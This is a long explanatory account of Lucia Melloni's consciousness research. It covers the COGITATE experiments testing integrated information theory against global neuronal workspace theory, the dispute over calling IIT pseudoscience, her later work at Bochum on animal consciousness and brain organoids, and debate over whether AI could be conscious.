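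The team recruited 256 people: 120 for fMRI, 102 for MEG and 34 epilepsy patients with intracranial electrodes. At least two laboratories collected data with each method. For fMRI and MEG, the researchers tuned their analyses on about a third of the usable data and then ran the final versions on the rest (73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG). Because intracranial recordings are rare, the researchers didn't split them, so the study's most detailed results weren't tested on separate data.

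Theory-neutral teams were to collect and analyse the data, but they were not entirely separate from the theories' proponents. The consortium's contribution list names Melanie Boly, a proponent of IIT, as principal investigator for the intracranial recordings in Wisconsin, though two colleagues collected the data there.

### Decoding what people saw

The team trained the classifiers to tell faces from objects in blocks where these categories were irrelevant to the task and tested them in blocks where the categories were relevant, or the reverse. For orientation, the classifiers chose among three views of a face.

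| Test | Chance | Posterior cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object, intracranial | 50% | Above 95% | About 70% |
| Face or object, fMRI | 50% | About 75% | About 60% |
| Face orientation, intracranial | 33% | About 95% | Not above chance |
| Face orientation, MEG | 33% | About 75% | 35% |
| Face orientation, fMRI | 33% | About 45% | Not above chance |

The face–object result is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex carries some information about what people see even when they have no use for it. In the intracranial data, this information lasted only about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds in the prefrontal cortex, but roughly as long as the image was shown in the posterior cortex.

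There was little evidence that prefrontal areas carried information about face orientation. The weak MEG result may be a signal that leaked from the back of the brain, and the intracranial data were about five to nine times more probable if the prefrontal areas carried no orientation information than if they did. People looking at a face usually see which way it is turned, so Ferrante and colleagues asked whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of or only abstract features such as category. The finding also challenges higher-order theories of consciousness that hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what people see.

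Adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones never improved the decoding of category or orientation in the intracranial and MEG data, and sometimes made it worse. IIT's proponents had predicted this, but the result doesn't count against GNWT, because that theory holds that prefrontal neurons pass information on without adding to it.

### Maintaining an experience

To test the second prediction, the team looked for electrodes that stayed active for as long as an image was on the screen. Of 657 electrodes in the posterior cortex, 25 did. Twelve of them, mostly in early visual areas, responded to every category, and 13 preferred particular categories, mainly faces. IIT's prediction held, but only in a small number of electrodes. Even among the 53 that responded selectively to faces, only eight stayed active throughout, while most of the others responded briefly when the face appeared.

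The team also checked what information the activity carried over time. Activity in the posterior cortex indicated an image's category throughout and, for objects, letters and false fonts, which one was shown. It stopped indicating the orientation of faces after half a second, although the face was still in view. The MEG data supported neither theory on this point.

GNWT did worse. In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted second burst when it disappeared. A looser search found one electrode that responded at both moments, but earlier than the theory predicts. The analysis could detect such a pattern, since it found one at ten electrodes in visual areas. The missing offset response is therefore the most damaging result for GNWT, because on this theory the workspace should register the change in what a person sees when an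 image gives way to a blank screen.

### Synchrony between areas

The third test returned to the subject of Melloni's early work. To measure synchrony the team used pairwise phase consistency (PPC), a relative of the phase-locking value. Let θ be the lag between the rhythms at two sites in one trial. The measure compares the lags of every possible pair of trials, j and k:

PPC = (2 / (N(N − 1))) · Σ cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

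Like the phase-locking value, PPC runs from about 0 for random lags to 1 for a constant lag. When there are few trials, the phase-locking value comes out too high because a few random lags rarely cancel completely, but PPC avoids this bias.

The results confirmed neither theory's prediction about synchrony between brain areas. IIT's proponents had predicted sustained synchrony in the gamma range. Activity at electrodes that responded preferentially to faces or objects did synchronise with activity in early visual areas, but for less than 0.75 seconds and at 2 to 25 Hz. Most of this effect arose because both areas responded to the appearance of the same image. The intracranial recordings showed no such synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the time window predicted by global neuronal workspace theory.

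The team then tried a measure it had not preregistered for this test, which tracks whether the strengths of two signals rise and fall together. It showed links between the face and object areas and the prefrontal cortex, in the gamma range and at the time GNWT predicts. Links with early visual areas were again brief. These results favour GNWT, but they are weaker evidence than a preregistered result because the researchers chose the measure after the planned one had failed.

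The result against IIT is limited by sparse coverage of early visual areas, which had only 12 electrodes, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The comparison with early visual areas relied on four patients for each category. MEG covered the whole brain and also showed no sustained gamma synchrony, but it is less precise. The evidence is therefore stronger on GNWT's offset response than on IIT's synchrony.

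### The theorists' replies

*Nature* published replies from both camps alongside the paper. Boly, Koch and Tononi wrote that the results support IIT's claim that the posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness and the prefrontal cortex unnecessary. They cited the better decoding from posterior areas and the activity that lasted as long as the image. They attributed the missing synchrony mainly to the lack of electrodes in early visual areas, and suggested that the relevant synchrony might occur at lower frequencies. They also objected that the team had departed from the preregistered plan by also including electrodes that did not stay active throughout.

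The complaint about electrodes is fair. The suggestion about lower frequencies came after the results, and the low-frequency synchrony the team found was brief and mostly a by-product of the image appearing. IIT's proponents also counted decoding as a success after agreeing that it was not a critical test, so they had little to lose from a bad result. The experiment also could not show that the posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness, because it recorded activity without interfering with any area, in healthy volunteers and patients whose prefrontal cortex was working throughout.

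In his reply, Dehaene emphasised the brief prefrontal activity that carried information about faces and objects even when they were irrelevant to the task. He took this as the ignition that GNWT predicts, though it came earlier than expected, at about 200 ms. He was unimpressed that IIT had correctly predicted lasting posterior activity, since visual neurons respond to images even under anaesthesia and any physiologist would have expected this activity. He added that the experiment had tested none of IIT's mathematics.

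Dehaene suggested that the offset response was missing because participants noticed each image and then let their thoughts wander before it disappeared. The disappearance gave them no useful information, so they may never have been conscious of it. He proposed making the disappearance more interesting, for instance by having an object slip behind a screen. As for orientation, he argued that prefrontal neurons that respond to different orientations are mixed together, so large electrodes and brain scanners blur their signals.

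The protocol partly supports his explanation of the missing response, because it predicted a burst at offset only if the person consciously detected the offset, and nobody measured whether participants did. But the theorists had accepted the design, in which the offset was always irrelevant, as a fair test. To keep the prediction, GNWT's proponents now need an experiment that checks when people notice an image disappearing.

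### The open letter of 2023

By the time the paper appeared, the project had become part of a much angrier dispute. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the manuscript for *Nature* in July 2023. He objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each theory, and he doubted that the project tested the theories meaningfully. He posted his review online in August and then helped write an open letter.

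The letter appeared on 15 September with 124 signatories and called IIT pseudoscience, as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported. The signatories complained that COGITATE had not tested IIT's fundamental claims. They also objected to the theory's implications, such as that plants might be slightly conscious, and to press coverage. In PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter*, one signatory cited the way some of IIT's proponents presented it in the popular press as a reason for signing.

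In a post reproduced by ScienceAlert, Chalmers, who had helped devise COGITATE's predictions, agreed that IIT has many problems but compared the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". The neuroscientist Anil Seth also thought the charge unwarranted, though he and Àlex Gómez-Marín also criticised the defence offered by IIT's supporters. The critics set out a fuller case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng et al., 2025), arguing that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied that the original letter had "much fervor and little fact".

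In The New York Times' account of the dispute, Melloni spoke about the purpose of the collaboration rather than the charge against IIT. She said she was pleased that the theorists were for the first time trying to resolve their disagreements instead of working in parallel.

The critics were right that COGITATE did not test phi, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged, but it did not test the core of GNWT either. The experiment also offers some evidence against the harshest version of the charge, because IIT's proponents committed in advance to a prediction about synchrony that then failed. It could not answer the better question of whether such failures can ever count against the core of the theory.

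Joel Snyder, one of the critics, made the more practical objection that other theories could have produced the same predictions. This is largely true of the predictions that succeeded. Several theories place visual experience in the posterior cortex, so finding information there does little to support IIT in particular. For this reason the consortium gave more weight to failed predictions than to successful ones. It declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. In 2025 Lau said he did not have the impression that the results had affected the theories.

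### Open data

The consortium has released the full data from the first experiment under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Researchers can download the fMRI, intracranial, and combined MEG and EEG recordings as raw files or in a standard format, or search an online database for single participants. The *Nature* paper did not report the EEG, so the combined recordings contain new material as well as data for checking the published results. A data paper on the MEG and EEG recordings followed in 2026.

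## Professor at Bochum: the second experiment, animal minds and AI (2024–2026)

In December 2024, while *Nature* was still reviewing the COGITATE paper, Ruhr-Universität Bochum announced that Melloni had accepted its Predictive Brain professorship. The post belongs to the Research Alliance Ruhr, which the universities of Bochum, Dortmund and Duisburg-Essen run with funding from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. According to the university's *27 Professors Already Appointed*, the alliance is creating more than 50 research professorships with reduced teaching, and Melloni was among the first 27 people appointed.

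Within the alliance she works at the Research Center One Health Ruhr. "One Health" is the idea that the health of people, animals and the environment are interdependent, so the centre's professors range from ecotoxicologists to brain researchers. One of them is Caspar Schwiedrzik, Melloni's co-author in Frankfurt on the expectation experiments and in the dispute over eye movements.

The announcement gives no starting date for Melloni, but the Predictive Brain Department was running by autumn 2025. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's notice *Postdoctoral Researcher (m/f/x)* then advertised a one-year post in the department, which it described as a newly established unit of the Faculty of Psychology. The post was on consciousness and memory, in a project with the University Health Network in Toronto. The department's stated mission is to find out how perception, consciousness and memory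 emerge from neural circuits, and how prediction shapes experience and behaviour in real-world settings. Melloni has also continued her research on hearing. CIFAR lists a 2025 paper she wrote with Ryszard Auksztulewicz and two others on how predictions about what will come and when jointly affect speech processing.

The affiliations listed on her publications changed slowly. A November 2025 article still lists the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics and New York University alongside Bochum. A conference poster listed only the Max Planck institute for her in March 2026, and only Bochum when she and her co-authors presented it again in May.

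### Missing a face during a video game

That poster came from COGITATE's second experiment. Participants in the first experiment saw every image, so the team could not compare seen with unseen images. Melloni and colleagues had preregistered both experiments together, with predictions that proponents of GNWT and IIT endorsed. The team was already finalising the second experiment when the first results appeared in *Nature*, according to a press release on the German science news service idw.

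In the second experiment, participants play an absorbing video game while faces and objects occasionally appear in the background. The images can be relevant or irrelevant to the player's task. Players notice some faces but miss others because they are busy with the game, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. Researchers usually make people miss an image by degrading it, for example by masking it, showing it only briefly or adding noise, as Melloni's groups had done in 2007 and 2012. Seen and unseen stimuli may then differ physically, so some of the difference in brain activity may come from the input. The second experiment avoids this by leaving the image intact. The Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* presents this as a more natural way of not seeing, since the images are conspicuous and stay up for a relatively long time.

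*Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, a 2026 poster by Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, reports results from the MEG and EEG recordings. Melloni and Mudrik are among its nine authors. The researchers wanted to separate seeing a face from reporting it, but they could not know which faces a player had seen without sometimes asking.

The team got round this by asking players about the stimulus in only a third of the trials. In these, the game paused as soon as the image disappeared, half a second after it had appeared, and the player said whether there had just been a stimulus. The researchers labelled these trials "seen" or "unseen" and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. In the other two thirds, the game continued without a pause. The researchers used the classifier to label these trials from their EEG, then looked for the signals of awareness in them.

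| Signal in the EEG | Time after the image appeared | Player asked | Player not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual awareness negativity, an early negative wave | About 220–270 ms | Present | Present |
| Negative wave over the front and middle of the scalp, with a positive wave over the back on both sides | About 320–550 ms | Present | Present |
| P3b, the main part of the late P3 wave | About 800–1,000 ms | Present | No evidence of it |

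The P3b appeared only when a question was asked, 300 to 500 ms after it. This agrees with Pitts' earlier experiments and makes it even harder to treat the P3b as part of seeing. The result does not necessarily count against GNWT, because its supporters can look for other signs of ignition.

The two earlier signals call for more caution. The classifier learned to distinguish seen from unseen trials by their EEG. If it relied on the early waves to do so, it would have selected trials that contain them, so finding them in the trials it labelled "seen" is partly a result of the sorting. The labels also can't be checked, because the players didn't report what they saw on those trials. And since a question might follow any image, players had some reason to watch the background throughout, so even the trials without a report involved a task.

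Pitts and colleagues suggest that awareness may need a second stage of processing after the visual awareness negativity, but the timing alone cannot establish this. In the terms Melloni and Aru used in 2012, attention is an obvious candidate for a prerequisite for awareness here, because players miss the face when they are attending to the game. The later waves might equally reflect the first moments of remembering the face. They fall in the period when GNWT predicts ignition, but a negative wave over the front of the scalp need not come from the prefrontal cortex.

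No full paper on the second experiment had appeared by July 2026, when the Cogitate Consortium's *Publications* listed only data papers from the first experiment for that year. Until the team publishes its full analyses, outsiders cannot judge how the two theories fared on the comparison the experiment was designed to make.

### Infants, bees and octopuses

COGITATE's participants could all say what they saw, even if the experimenters did not always ask, but most creatures that might be conscious cannot. In the opinion article *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025), Yuranny Cabral-Calderin, Julio Hechavarria and Melloni argue that the field draws too much of its knowledge from healthy human adults, and that tests designed around those adults can either miss consciousness or wrongly detect it in anyone else. They want to borrow from neuroethology, which studies the neural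 mechanisms behind animals' natural behaviour. Cabral-Calderin belongs to Melloni's Frankfurt group, and Hechavarria runs a laboratory at another Frankfurt institute.

They begin with a distinction by the philosopher Ned Block. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, what it is like to be in pain or to see red. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, decisions and action. Only access consciousness shows directly in behaviour. They adopt the hypothesis that access builds on experience, so a researcher who finds access in an animal can infer that it has experiences. They also allow for experience with little access, and suggest some fish, insects and octopus-like animals as possible cases.

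The framework comes from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who proposed in 1963 that a full explanation of any behaviour must answer four questions. Cabral-Calderin and her co-authors ask them of consciousness, and work through an example using a theory that gives selective attention a central role:

| Tinbergen's question | Asked of consciousness | What researchers would do in the example |
|---|---|---|
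| Mechanism | What neural machinery makes this animal conscious? | Record from brain structures involved in attention while the animal behaves naturally, including in distant relatives of ours such as insects and octopuses |
| Function | What does consciousness do for the animal where it lives? | See how attention shifts as the animal forages or watches for predators, and stimulate the structures to see whether behaviour changes |
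| Development | How does consciousness arise and change over a lifetime? | Follow the same mechanisms in infants as they mature |
| Evolution | Which other species have it? | Compare the neural markers between close and distant relatives |

It helps to ask all four questions because each answer limits the others. If, according to a theory, a particular circuit produces consciousness, researchers can find out when that circuit matures in children and whether it exists in birds. Most theories so far have addressed only the first question, and the article acknowledges that their evidence is mainly correlational and mainly about vision. It calls for experiments that interfere with brain activity as well as recording it. It also repeats Melloni's 2012 advice to look for signals that persist when the stimulus, task and report change, and adds that researchers can now do this by pooling openly shared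 raw recordings from many experiments.

The article gathers evidence that human consciousness begins to form before birth. Connections between the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, and the cortex appear around week 25 of pregnancy. Fetuses respond to touch and sound, and newborns recognise their mother's voice. Until the late 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborns without anaesthesia because they misjudged what a newborn can feel. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues report wide agreement that the pathways for pain exist by week 24, but continuing debate about earlier stages.

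Still, neither having the brain connections needed for an experience nor responding to a sound shows that a newborn is having an experience. Melloni's own patients in New York tracked invented words that they could not recognise minutes later. Similarly, a newborn who responds to a familiar voice has learned something but may not be aware of it. Caution in surgery is justified even while this question is unsettled, because wrongly withholding pain relief would do so much harm.

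Researchers have usually tested animals for consciousness by training them on laboratory tasks, such as remembering an image for a few seconds and then choosing the one that matches. Mammals and birds do well. Reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects give mixed results, but the article notes that an animal may fail because the task is stressful or means nothing to it. Success is also ambiguous, because people can hold some information in working memory unconsciously. The article favours evidence from behaviour closer to an animal's normal life. Bees put up with unpleasant conditions to reach a better reward, octopuses process signals of injury centrally in a way that resembles pain, and cleaner fish have passed versions of the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise itself.

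Birds also matter because they lack a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, yet can do much of what mammals do, so consciousness may not require a neocortex. If birds are conscious, the cortical locations that COGITATE tested can at most describe how consciousness arises in humans, and the more general parts of GNWT and IIT would have to explain it in other species.

The article recommends describing how a species is conscious rather than asking whether it is. It uses a scheme by the philosopher Jonathan Birch with five dimensions: how rich perception is, how rich emotional evaluation is, how unified experience is at one moment, how continuous it is over time, and how aware the animal is of itself. An octopus and a crow could then have different profiles without either ranking above the other.

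The framework's weak point is its starting assumptions. Following the philosopher Kristin Andrews, the article proposes that researchers start by assuming that many animals are conscious. It also adopts the working hypothesis that consciousness helps them behave adaptively, though it acknowledges that nobody has a definitive answer about what consciousness is for. A bee's trade-off between discomfort and sugar is much stronger evidence of experience for someone who already believes that experience serves to guide such trade-offs than for someone who thinks a bee could make the same choice without feeling anything. The four questions can organise the search and expose a theory whose answers don't fit together, but they don't supply a test that would persuade a sceptic.

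### Organoids and AI

AI and brain organoids, both made by humans, fall outside this evolutionary picture. Brain organoids are tiny clusters of lab-grown cells that behave like parts of a human brain. The 2025 article mentions them only in its abstract, which groups them with AI as examples of unconscious systems.

A year later, Melloni addressed organoids directly in an article with Stanislas Dehaene, whose theory COGITATE had just challenged. The article, published in a special issue of *Neuron* in November 2026, proposes an experimental framework for testing whether an organoid is conscious. In Weiler's *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (2026), a report from the Bochum university news service, Melloni says she does not think organoids are currently conscious. She considers it conceivable that they will be in future, given how fast the technology is developing,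 and wants researchers to work out the tests now.

She and several colleagues also want an international body to regulate organoid research. She expects the research to bring major discoveries, and says that scientists must pursue them ethically and involve the public. In 2025 she attended a conference at Asilomar in California that was a first step towards involving the public. Weiler links this aim to the Ruhr Innovation Lab, an alliance of the universities in Bochum and Dortmund that will receive excellence funding from January 2027. Melloni belongs to its research area on the healthy mind.

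The 2025 article's one argument about AI is that researchers who take verbal report as the sign of consciousness will underrate animals, which cannot speak, and overrate large language models, which speak fluently but lack biological detail, a natural environment and a shared evolutionary history. The warning about speech is sound, since these models learned from text in which people describe their experiences. The rest of the argument is less secure. The article counts purposeful behaviour as evidence of consciousness in bees, but presumably would not count it in a machine. Shared ancestry gives a reason for the difference, because a bee's nervous system is related to ours and similar behaviour may therefore have a similar cause. The inference from behaviour is weaker for a machine, but this doesn't show that a machine can't be conscious, and the article offers no separate argument that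 consciousness needs biology.

Whether a machine could be conscious depends largely on which theory one applies. Under GNWT, a machine that broadcast information in the right way could in principle be conscious. Under IIT, one machine could be conscious and another not, even if both ran the same program, because consciousness depends on how their physical parts affect one another. COGITATE's results don't support either theory strongly enough for it to decide such a case by itself.

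Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi took a firmer view in *Nature* in 2026, arguing that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should treat this as their default position. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming objects that they define intelligence so broadly that it includes any ability one could measure in a machine. He argues that this definition rules out AI consciousness by argument before anyone has run an experiment.
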